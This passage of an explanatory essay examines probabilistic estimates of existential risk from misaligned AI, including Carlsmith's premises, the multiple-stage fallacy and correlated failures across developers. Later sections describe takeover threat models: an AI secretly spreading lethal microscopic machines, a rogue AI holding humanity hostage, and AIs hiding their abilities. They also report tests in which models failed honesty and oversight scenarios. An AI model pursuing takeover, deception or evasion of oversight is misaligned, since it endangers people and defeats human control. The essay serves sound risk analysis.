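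The definitions don't leave out other developers, because they cover all extremely powerful AI, and the discussion of bans is explicit that everyone needs to take part. A reader who fills in the numbers could still make the mistake. Suppose the person who gives each route 50% was thinking of a ban in the leading countries and alignment at the leading company. If a worldwide ban and alignment at every developer have only a 25% chance each, the risk is 50% × 75% × 75% × 50%, or about 14%, more than double the 6.25% that results from giving each route 50%.

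Another correction lowers the estimate. The philosopher Leonard Dung, one of the critics Cappelen and colleagues reply to, pointed out that humanity might survive with both aligned and misaligned AIs in the world, because the aligned ones hold the others back. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth route to survival and agree that leaving out routes makes their estimate an upper bound, though they doubt that it is far too high. This route matters here because it doesn't need every developer to succeed. If it had a 30% chance of working after the other four had failed, the 14% would fall to about 10%.

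They illustrate the fifth route with a simple model in which AIs bargain and the aligned ones get a share of the world's resources proportional to their numbers. Humanity then survives with part of the total, even though some developers failed. They note that this could fail if the AIs fight instead of bargaining, if the misaligned ones can easily destroy humanity whatever the others do, or if an alignment tax leaves the aligned AIs weaker than the misaligned ones. The tax also gives developers a reason to skip safety.

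### Where the charge holds

Of the three estimates, Bentham's Bulldog's is the most open to the charge of leaving out all but one developer, at both of the stages where alignment is supposed to work. Carlsmith's is open to it mainly in his choice of 65% for his fourth premise, and perhaps in the cases he sets aside at his third. Readers of *AI Survival Stories* may leave out the other developers when they supply their own numbers for a ban and for alignment.

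This pattern probably comes partly from how people write such lists. People listing what must go wrong naturally write that "some" system escapes control, which already covers the careless developer. A list of what might go right needs "every" in the same place, but people tend to leave it out because "we solve alignment" sounds complete without it. Carlsmith's estimate also stops at 2070, while the other two run for thousands of years or longer, which gives many more developers time to appear. To avoid the mistake, an estimator can write "every developer that matters, for the whole period" into each step that needs it, then check whether the original number still seems right.

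## Is multiplying many steps the mistake?

Some critics would distrust Carlsmith's 5% estimate even if only one developer could build dangerous AI. They think people who split any event into many steps and multiply the probabilities will usually get a number that is too low. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example comes from an American election.

### Trump's six stages

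In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through: the early free-for-all, heavier scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the collection of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. According to the Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

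By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 25%, because they gave Trump a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from that month, Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in 2015 might not have been crazy. He objected that Silver had in effect predicted that Trump would still face even odds at each of the last two stages after passing the first four.

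Yudkowsky blames this kind of mistake mainly on failing to learn from the earlier steps. A forecaster has to estimate Trump's chance of passing the fifth stage by assuming he has already passed the first four, which would probably make him a stronger candidate than he looked. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

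A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each stage 40% of the time. His chance of passing the first stage is then 20% × 90% + 80% × 40% = 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate, so his chance of passing the next one rises.

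| Stage | Chance of passing, given the earlier successes | Chance of having passed every stage so far | The same, at 50% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% | 1.6% |

After four successes, the chance that Trump is a strong candidate has risen from 20% to 86%, and his chance of passing both remaining stages is 72%. The inputs are invented, and inputs that give a result close to the market's figure are easy to find. Still, the model multiplies six numbers, as Silver did, and its answer is seven times higher than his because the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier successes.

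Silver came to a similar view of the total. The election forecaster Sam Wang (2016) reports in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that Silver later wrote he should have started from a probability of 10% to 12%. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver admitting that he made "a big mistake" by not basing his early forecasts of Trump's chances on a statistical model, so the six 50% figures were closer to a pundit's guesses.

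The comparison with the market is a little unfair to him, though, because bettors in March knew how comfortably Trump had won, while a forecast made in August has to average over easy and narrow wins. One nomination also can't show how often the method fails.

The next error Yudkowsky describes is overlooking alternative routes that make a step on the list unnecessary. He didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital does give an example, in which Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. That could equally count as poor conditioning, since a candidate who arrives with enough delegates has few steps left to pass.

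For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the correction as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(outcome with the specified catastrophe) + P(outcome without it)

The second term covers cases such as people gradually and permanently losing power with no single disaster, and leaving it out of the estimate is the same as setting it to zero.

The last error is habitually choosing middling numbers. If an event really has a 90% chance and someone breaks it into ten steps, each step needs an average probability of about 99%. A person who gives each step 90%, thinking it immodest to go higher, will get 35%, and more steps will lower the answer further. Yudkowsky suggests that the market's 74% for Trump must have meant something like 90% for collecting the delegates and 80% for the convention. He thinks those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to point to. He adds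 that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more steps.

A commenter on Carlsmith's page of reviews pointed out that leaving a step off a list has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%. Nobody calls an estimate arrogant for leaving out the step "physics keeps working as usual". But adding ten such steps at 99% each, to avoid claiming certainty, lowers the estimate by about a tenth.

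Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this style of reasoning. The three errors he describes don't justify that conclusion, because each is a mistake in the numbers or in the list of stages, and a careful estimator could avoid all three. One reader of his post complained that the name makes it easy to confuse making these mistakes with merely breaking an event into stages. If the name covers both, a critic can dismiss an estimate for having six stages without finding a wrong number in it.

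### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's worst example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of his own chance of benefiting from cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Kaufman had listed around 30 things that could go wrong. He answered the charges one at a time in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

He wrote that he had used conditional probabilities and had explained this in a footnote. For instance, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. He had also tried to imagine what each success would imply. He thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world able to scan it would probably have very cheap computers.

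He also saw no important alternative route. He gave less than a 0.1% chance to doctors reviving the body itself rather than simulating the brain, because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He admitted that an early version of his list had too many categories for "other" problems, which together made up a 75% chance of failure, but he had since corrected that. He denied looking for a low answer, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up.

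Kaufman accepted that it is very hard to take a string of imagined successes into account, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this problem could affect Kaufman's cryonics estimate. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody develops the technology for revival. An estimator would have to look for explanations like this before every later step, which is at least possible with six steps but close to hopeless with 30.

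Kaufman also thought that two examples, Silver's and his own, were too few to condemn a method. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each step of a sale, and said this works much better than guessing the overall share. The comparison helps less with AI, because a business can count how many visitors reached the payment page and how many of them paid, but there are no similar counts for estimating how likely Carlsmith's fourth premise is if the first three are true.

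A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that identified the first superforecasters, recalled that the best forecasters broke questions into steps all the time. Risk assessors do it too. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which adapts methods from established industries, treats splitting complex scenarios into separate parts as a fundamental principle. The practice therefore has a good reputation among professional forecasters, although most of them work on events with more precedents than an AI takeover.

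Multiplying many probabilities doesn't have to produce a small number, either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied seven conditional probabilities. To test whether their framework was a trick, they used the same seven events to estimate the chance that AI would transform the economy by 2100, and got about 41%. That requires an average of 88% per step, while anything below 1% requires an average below 52%. The check shows that the method can give a fairly high number when its users think the outcome is fairly likely, but not that the estimates for 2043 were right.

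### Soares against the 5 percent

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each one about 50%, so a list of n steps will give about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Carlsmith's six premises would then give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and the three-premise version in his appendix would give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. Soares worries that the 5% reflects the format more than anything about AI.

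Carlsmith's answers only partly fit this explanation. If he had been drawn all the way to 50% on every premise, his overall estimate would have risen from about 1.6% with six premises to 12.5% with three. It stayed at about 5%. The last two numbers in his short version are 35% and 20%, and a pull towards the middle would have made them higher. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he wrote the short version as a summary of the long one and already knew its result. It also doesn't show whether he accounted enough for the earlier premises when he chose those two numbers.

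Soares tried both versions himself. He gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had predicted that the longer list would give the lower answer, and he took the gap as a sign that he too was failing to condition enough. His actual estimate is higher than either product, partly because he also expects some catastrophes that the premises don't cover.

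The gap comes from two changes. In the short version, Soares gave a single 95% to deployed systems causing an existential catastrophe. In the long version, he gave 95% to the systems doing a trillion dollars of damage and another 95% to that damage growing until people lose control, which multiply to about 90%. His figure for the difficulty of alignment also fell from 95% to 90%. He was rounding to the nearest five points, and when the true answers are close to 100%, such rounding lowers the final estimate with each extra step.

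Eight points is small, however, compared with the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, who get 77% and about 5% on the same three premises. Most of the gap comes from the second premise, which Soares puts at 95% and Carlsmith at 35%, and the third, which they put at 95% and 20%. Soares thinks that civilisation would waste any warning shots, and that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. He calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicts that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. These disagreements are about the world, and would remain if both men estimated the risk in a single step.

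Soares gives a general reason for the probabilities of the later stages to be high. The future usually surprises people, so if the first one or two stages someone predicted do happen, that person probably understood something correctly, and the remaining stages deserve more confidence than they did at the start.

### What Carlsmith says in defence

Carlsmith first replies to Soares that some claims really are conjunctive. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. It is right to break this prediction into steps and multiply their probabilities, and the tiny result is correct. Other claims, such as a detailed forecast of how a technology will develop over five years, are also conjunctive, though less obviously. He thinks no rule about the number of steps can replace judgment about how conjunctive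 a claim is.

Carlsmith also thinks a good list should include whatever connects the steps as a premise. He suggests that Silver's list should have included the premise that Trump was a really effective campaigner, as the table above does with its two kinds of candidate. The estimator must then add the chance that Trump wins without being an effective campaigner.

An estimate with fewer steps isn't automatically more reliable. Carlsmith notes in his report that a very short list, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how much has to happen. He regards three premises as close to the minimum, because powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. A reasonable person can be unsure about each for different reasons. For example, he thinks the difficulty of alignment has little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives or how competently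 governments respond.

He does see some connections between the premises. Trillion-dollar disasters and a complete loss of control may occur together more often than he estimated, and he told Soares he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise for that reason. He also suggests that the most important link might be whether Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general". If Yudkowsky is right about the early premises, he is more likely to be right about the later ones.

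Carlsmith thinks most routes to an AI takeover pass through his premises. A takeover by misaligned systems would almost always involve over a trillion dollars of damage and people losing power, so the last three premises are unlikely to be false in such a story. He doesn't believe that the exceptions, such as weak incentives or an easy alignment problem that people still get wrong, make up close to half of the risk. Even if they made up half, adding them would only double his 5% estimate. Someone who thinks the right number is 50% or more therefore has to dispute the premises themselves.

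### Do the premises rise and fall together?

About a dozen people reviewed Carlsmith's report, and most gave a probability for each premise. Carlsmith collected their answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In 2023 a LessWrong user checked whether reviewers who gave one premise a high probability also gave the others high probabilities. The user converted the probabilities to log-odds, a scale that spreads out numbers close to 0% and 100%, and calculated a correlation for each of the 15 possible pairs among the six premises.

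Thirteen of the 15 correlations were positive. If they were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of 13 or more being positive would be about 0.4%. But the user told readers to put almost no trust in that figure. The correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same few people, and the user wondered whether the result would have gone into the post if it had pointed the other way. The data also needed some repair, which meant dropping one reviewer and dividing some of Soares's combined answers evenly among several premises.

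Even a solid pattern of this kind would be a fact about reviewers. Gloomy people may give high numbers to everything, even if the premises themselves are not linked. Whether different developers tend to fail together is a separate question. The pattern still matters to anyone who is unsure which reviewer to believe.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave the six premises 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to about 44%. A reader who thinks Kokotajlo and Carlsmith are equally likely to have the right numbers should estimate about 24%, halfway between Kokotajlo's 44% and Carlsmith's 5%. But averaging their answers premise by premise and then multiplying gives only about 18%.

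The second calculation goes wrong because it gives the two men equal weight for every premise. Kokotajlo gave the first three premises a 52% chance of all being true, and Carlsmith gave them 21%. If those premises come true, that is evidence for Kokotajlo, and the reader's trust in him should rise from 50% to about 71% before the fourth premise is considered. The LessWrong post argues that people rarely make this adjustment. When they imagine the early premises coming true, they change their minds about those premises but not about the general outlook that made them doubtful, which also produces their later numbers.

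The post treats errors in the conditional probabilities as a bigger problem than missed routes. Five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the product covers only the one in which all are true, but the post's author, like Carlsmith, expects few takeovers in the other 31. In the main exception, the third premise is false because each AI is aligned on its own, but people might still lose control to a large system of them. If nearly every route to takeover requires all five premises to be true, a large error in the estimate has to come from the conditional probabilities.

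In the example, the correction raises the estimate by about a third. It would be larger for a reader choosing between more extreme outlooks, as in the model of Trump's campaign, where it raised the estimate sevenfold. Its size depends on how much the outlooks differ and how much the reader initially trusts the pessimistic one, so no single multiplier can correct every six-step estimate.

### Marbles and cars that won't start

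One sign of trouble would be a gap between the product of a person's step estimates and their direct estimate of the overall probability. Good Judgment described the multiple-stage fallacy to the 21 superforecasters it surveyed and asked whether the two methods gave different results. They did for the group, whose product was the lower figure. Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave step estimates that multiplied to 0.4%, but he would have directly predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's product was 44%, compared with an overall estimate of 65%, and he gave the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason for the difference.

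These gaps show that people are inconsistent, but not which of the two numbers is wrong. Garfinkel thought the number of steps might have biased his estimate downwards, even if the argument really does have that many. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt the direct estimates too.

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred the seven draws, even though 0.9⁷ is about 48%, which makes that the less likely event. They seem to have started from 90% and adjusted downward too little.

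This helps defenders of step-by-step estimates. If people overrate a chain of likely steps when they judge it as a whole, then multiplying corrects a real bias, and we should expect the product to be lower than the gut estimate. The support is limited because Bar-Hillel's bettors knew the chance of every draw and the draws were independent. Her experiment therefore could not test whether people fail to condition properly on earlier steps, the mistake Yudkowsky considers most important.

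Another part of the same experiment supports the critics. People could bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which only 10% were red. The chance of that is about 52%, yet most preferred the 50% bet on a single draw, so they underrated an event that had seven opportunities to happen. Someone who starts with a single developer's small chance of disaster and then adjusts for there being several developers may likewise adjust too little.

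In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied what happens when a list leaves out possibilities. They showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason would cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw it put about 8% of failures in that last branch.

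Other people saw a diagram with three of the named branches removed. Failures from those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen a great deal.

| Branches removed | What "all other problems" should have received | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |

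People largely overlooked the possibilities they weren't shown, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. This supports the critics' complaint about neglected routes. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his premises, but people tend to underestimate leftover categories like this.

Overlooking possibilities can also push a conjunctive estimate up. Each of Carlsmith's premises is a point at which the catastrophe might fail to happen. If there is another way to avoid it that nobody has thought of, the premises leave it out and their product will be too high. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause more important when the diagram split it into two branches, so an author who lists many separate routes to disaster can inflate the total by dividing the routes finely.

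## How much risk does each further developer add?

Here, a developer fails if it ever deploys misaligned AI, even if others then contain it. Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of failing. How likely is it that at least one fails?

As with the five companies deciding whether to deploy a system, it is easiest to start with the chance that nobody fails, which is 90% for one developer, 81% for two and 73% for three. In all the remaining cases somebody fails. For n independent developers who each fail with probability p, this gives

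P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10%, the chance of at least one failure is 27% for three developers, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. A group of ten companies is therefore more likely than not to include a failure, even though each has a 90% chance of success. Each new developer adds less risk than the one before, because its failure changes the outcome only if all the earlier ones have succeeded. The second developer adds 9 percentage points, the tenth adds 3.9, and the thirtieth adds about half a point.

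The formula keeps p fixed as more developers join, but the competitive pressure that Carlsmith describes could raise it. A newcomer can therefore add risk without failing itself, by making the other developers hurry. If ten developers hurried each other until each had a 15% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 80%.

The 65% also depends on the developers being independent. Without that assumption, their individual chances only determine a range:

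largest single p ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ sum of all the p's, or 100% if the sum is higher

For ten developers who each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be anywhere from 10% to 100%. It is 10% if all ten fail in the same tenth of cases and succeed in the rest. It is 100% if exactly one developer fails in every case, as would happen if ten companies competed for a single contract, each was equally likely to win it, and the winner always deployed misaligned AI. The chance can exceed 65%, the figure for independent failures, only if success by some developers makes failure by another more likely. If the main link between developers is that they all face the same technical problem, the chance is between 10% and 65%.

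### When failures share a cause

A common cause is a shared fact, such as how hard alignment is, that makes several developers fail or succeed together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that alignment is so hard that all ten developers fail. Otherwise, each fails independently with probability 5.3%. Any one developer still has a 10% chance of failing, since 5% + 95% × 5.3% is about 10%. But the chance that at least one fails is now

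5% + 95% × (1 − 0.947¹⁰) = 45%

instead of 65%. To see where the missing 20 points went, imagine 1,000 worlds with ten developers in each. Since every developer fails a tenth of the time, there are about 1,000 failures in total, with or without a common cause. If the failures are independent, they fall in about 650 different worlds. With the common cause, 500 of them occur in the 50 worlds where alignment is too hard for anyone. The other 500 are spread over the remaining 950 worlds and reach about 400 of them.

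The double-counting reply to the critics is that further developers don't each add a fresh 10% chance of failure if their failures share a cause. Applying the independent formula here means treating the ten failures in a too-hard world as separate bad luck, although they all have one explanation. Conditional probability gives the same result. Once one developer has succeeded, alignment can't have been too hard for everyone, so each of the other nine has a 5.3% chance of failing, not 10%. The chance that at least one of the ten fails is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.947⁹, which is again 45%.

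Each further developer still brings a new 5.3% chance of failure, and these chances accumulate. The table compares three cases in which every developer has the same 10% chance of failing. In the last column, there is a 9% chance that all the developers fail together, and otherwise each has about a 1.1% chance of failing.

| Number of developers | No shared risk | 5% chance that all fail together | 9% chance that all fail together |
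|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 12% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 19% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% | 35% |

With half of each developer's risk shared, ten developers are still more than four times as likely to produce a failure as one. Later developers also add more risk when failures have a shared cause. In the middle column, the thirtieth developer adds about one percentage point, roughly twice what it would add if failures were independent, because it is more likely that none of the first 29 has failed. The double-counting reply makes the number of developers nearly irrelevant only if almost all the risk is shared, as in the last column. Even there, thirty developers carry more than three times the risk of one.

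There is reason to think that much of the risk is shared across developers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that a developer treat serious misalignment in any leading model, including a competitor's, as evidence about how hard alignment is in general, and explain why it doesn't expect the same problem in its own models. The reason is that the theoretical causes of misalignment, such as rewarding a system for the wrong thing, aren't specific to one company's way of training.

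Ignoring the links between developers makes the combined figure too high, whereas ignoring the links between premises made the step-by-step product too low. When events tend to happen together, it becomes more likely that all of them happen and less likely that at least one does. This explains both errors, as well as Carlos's streaky shots. Knowing that events are correlated is therefore not enough to tell which way an estimate is wrong. An estimator could make both mistakes, and they would partly cancel.

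Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with the same numbers, but in which disaster happens only if all ten safety techniques fail. Each technique fails 10% of the time. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation raises the risk here because one working technique is enough to prevent disaster. Similarly, a common cause raises the chance that all ten developers fail from one in ten billion to 5%, even though it lowers the chance of at least one failure from 65% to 45%. If all ten fail, nobody has an aligned AI to help contain the misaligned ones.

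### Caution differs between developers

The critics answer that developers share the difficulty of alignment but not their level of caution. Carlsmith makes both points. He says the safety of different AI systems can be correlated even if their developers never coordinate, and one reason he gives is how easy alignment is. He then argues that more developers add risk if safety requires caution, and adds that some may work without restraint from market pressure, regulators or the threat of lawsuits.

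When developers differ, the formula for independent failures uses each one's own probability:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose eight developers each have a 5% chance of failing and two careless ones each have a 30% chance. The average is still 10%, and the chance of at least one failure is 67%, close to the 65% for ten developers who each have a 10% chance. The result changes more if the risk is concentrated in one developer. If nine developers each have a 2% chance and the tenth has an 82% chance, the average is again 10%, but the chance of at least one failure is 85%.

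Differences in caution affect the bottom of the range more than the top. However closely the developers' failures are linked, the chance that at least one fails can't be lower than the riskiest developer's own chance of failing. That minimum was 10% with ten identical developers, but it is 30% in the group with two careless developers and 82% in the lopsided group. The double-counting reply can therefore justify lowering an estimate that counts the same risk twice, but only down to this minimum.

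A calculation can include both a shared cause of failure and different levels of caution. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that alignment is too hard for everybody. If it is not, eight careful developers each have a 2% chance of failing and two careless ones each have a 20% chance. The overall chance that at least one fails is then 48%. With only the two careless developers it would be 39%, so the eight careful ones together add only nine points. One more careful developer would add about one point, while one more careless developer would add about ten. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless one also knows how careful they are.

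A company's caution also depends partly on competition and weak laws, which affect many companies at once. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, overall grades ranged from C+ to F. In the category the index calls existential safety, which matters most here, the best grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed, so the developers differ less in that category than they do overall.

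The companies' order in the same index also changed, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. An estimator who gives each company a fixed level of caution will miss such changes. If dangerous AI remains possible for decades, a usually careful company could still become careless for a time, so its p has to cover its worst years as well as its typical ones.

### Do different companies' AIs make the same mistakes?

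For more on what might link developers, Carlsmith refers readers to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argued in 2020 that the first advanced AI systems would probably be much alike. He expected most organisations to buy or license an existing system, because training one would cost far more than running it. Those that did compete would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be very expensive. Developers would also use the first systems to help build later ones, and the later ones would inherit whatever alignment the first had. He thought developers who took greater risks would eventually build systems too, but that these would be too far behind the best to be very dangerous. The prediction that most organisations would buy or license has not held among the leaders, since all nine companies in the safety index develop their own models. Similar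 methods could still give them similar problems, unless alignment depends mostly on the last stages of training, where companies may differ more.

Researchers have since measured how often different companies' models make the same mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, about 5% of the total. A statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. Chen's explanation, which has the same form as the common-cause example, is that a few problems make every model fail and each model errs independently on the rest. The result depended on the type of test. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, there was no question that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, all the models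 got the same 10 wrong.

Chen also proves that comparing models two at a time can never determine either how often a whole group fails together or how often at least one member fails. Suppose three developers each fail half the time, and every pair is independent, so knowing whether one has failed tells you nothing about whether another has. At least one fails 87.5% of the time if all three are fully independent, 75% if the number of failures is always zero or two, and 100% if it is always one or three.

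*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of the at-least-one formula. It simulates a job market in which up to 20 firms use randomly chosen AI models to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviews its top quarter. If the rankings were independent, all 20 firms would reject the same applicant only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of the time. In the simulation, this happened to about 20% of applicants. Some of this is not error, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere, and some firms will have drawn the same model. Still, anyone using the independent formula would have expected nearly every applicant to get an interview.

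How strong the similarity looks depends on the measure.

- On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often, even if different companies had made them.
- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasts of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about world events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible causes.
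- Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a weaker link among 38 models. They used a scale on which 0 means chance and 1 means that two models always fail together with the same wrong answer. Pairs that wrote most alike on unrelated topics averaged 0.17, and pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.09.
- In computer code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which goes against the pattern Kim and colleagues reported.

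These results make full independence hard to believe, but they are only indirect evidence about alignment. A wrong answer usually shows that a model lacks some knowledge or skill, whereas a misaligned AI might know the right answer and pursue something else. The 60% figure is especially indirect because it measures how often two models that are both wrong are wrong in the same way, but two developers who lose control of their AIs in different ways have both failed. A developer's failure also depends on people's decisions about how long to test a system and whether to release it, which none of these experiments measured.

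Tests of behaviour are more relevant to the question. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine providers on 904 scenarios in which honesty or obedience to human oversight put the model at some disadvantage. Models passed between 43% and 90% of the scenarios. Two Anthropic models came top and all three Mistral models came last, so models from different companies can behave very differently even if they share many wrong answers. But all the model families were poor at resisting people who tried to trick them into misbehaving. This is roughly what we would expect if some of the risk is common to all developers and the rest differs between them.

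## Is one developer's failure enough for a catastrophe?

A developer fails when it deploys misaligned AI, but other developers or a government might still contain the damage. The failure is decisive if it becomes a global catastrophe because nobody contains it. The "someone will build it anyway" argument depends mostly on the premise that careless developers' failures would be decisive. If others can nearly always contain these failures, ten careless companies may add less risk than one careful company in the lead.

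### Why one might be enough

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares distinguishes an AI that makes a lot of money on the stock market from one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. He thinks they differ mostly in how well they think, not in their access to factories or armies. An AI with an internet connection could get money anonymously and hire people to do physical work, such as making RNA to order, without meeting them. His example of a weapon is a swarm of microscopic machines that silently spreads into everyone's bloodstream, then kills everyone at once.

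He also expects this ability to arrive suddenly. An AI that gets 90% of the way through designing such a machine doesn't have a weapon that is 90% as effective. Similarly, he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If he is right, the first AI to gain this ability will face opponents with nothing comparable.

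Carlsmith found the six-year-olds more convincing than the 90% design, because technology that almost works is often useful. Early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved over the years. He also noticed that stories of one AI taking over are harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking. Soares thinks an AI could well have those abilities, and that they are easily enough to support his argument.

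Soares's argument depends on how far ahead the first dangerous AI is, but Harms's doesn't need a sudden jump. He describes a lone rogue AI that holds humanity hostage in a world where most AIs are aligned. It might use "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules), or threaten to release self-copying machines whose waste heat would cook the Earth. Even if the aligned AIs were stronger in every other way, that wouldn't help unless they could block the weapon itself, so Harms's argument depends on whether a defence exists.

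On Soares's view, the leading developers also matter more than the careless ones behind them. If the first AI past the threshold wins, it will usually belong to a leading developer. A careless follower becomes the main danger only if the leaders cross the threshold first, align their AI, and then don't use it to stop everyone else.

### Why others might contain it

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who pioneered training AI from human feedback, rejects the idea that a single failure would bring sudden doom. He agrees that this would happen if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, but he expects AI to improve more gradually. By the time one system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he thinks, other systems would already have transformed human research or killed people in "more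 boring ways". He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready, because developers keep training their systems to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back.

Aligned AIs could also help without any single dramatic act. Christiano suggests that they could speed up alignment research, demonstrate how dangerous misaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that might otherwise let a misaligned AI grow explosively. For instance, if other AIs have already fixed the easy software flaws and taken the easy profits, a new misaligned AI will find it harder to gather money and computers.

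In the same post, Christiano writes that an AI catastrophe could well be an abrupt coup that people have little chance to resist. He also thinks humanity would probably lose control if incredibly powerful misaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere. But he doubts that one system will get far ahead of the rest. If he is right, a catastrophe is more likely to involve many systems going wrong together, and a cause shared by all developers matters more than one developer's carelessness.

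Another reason for hope is that careless developers may be too far behind to do much harm, but the gap can be small. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the best American models and was potentially much cheaper to use. The White House accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If the accusation is true, followers can stay close by copying, although they can't copy the outputs of systems the leaders keep private. This doesn't show that Moonshot is careless, but it does show that a careless company might not be far behind.

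Carlsmith argues that better-aligned AIs might not protect everyone, because an alignment tax would handicap them. For example, a cautious developer's AI might have to wait for human approval while a misaligned one acts. Soares adds that defenders have a more delicate job, since they must stop the danger and leave the world in good shape, while an AI indifferent to people can use far cruder methods.

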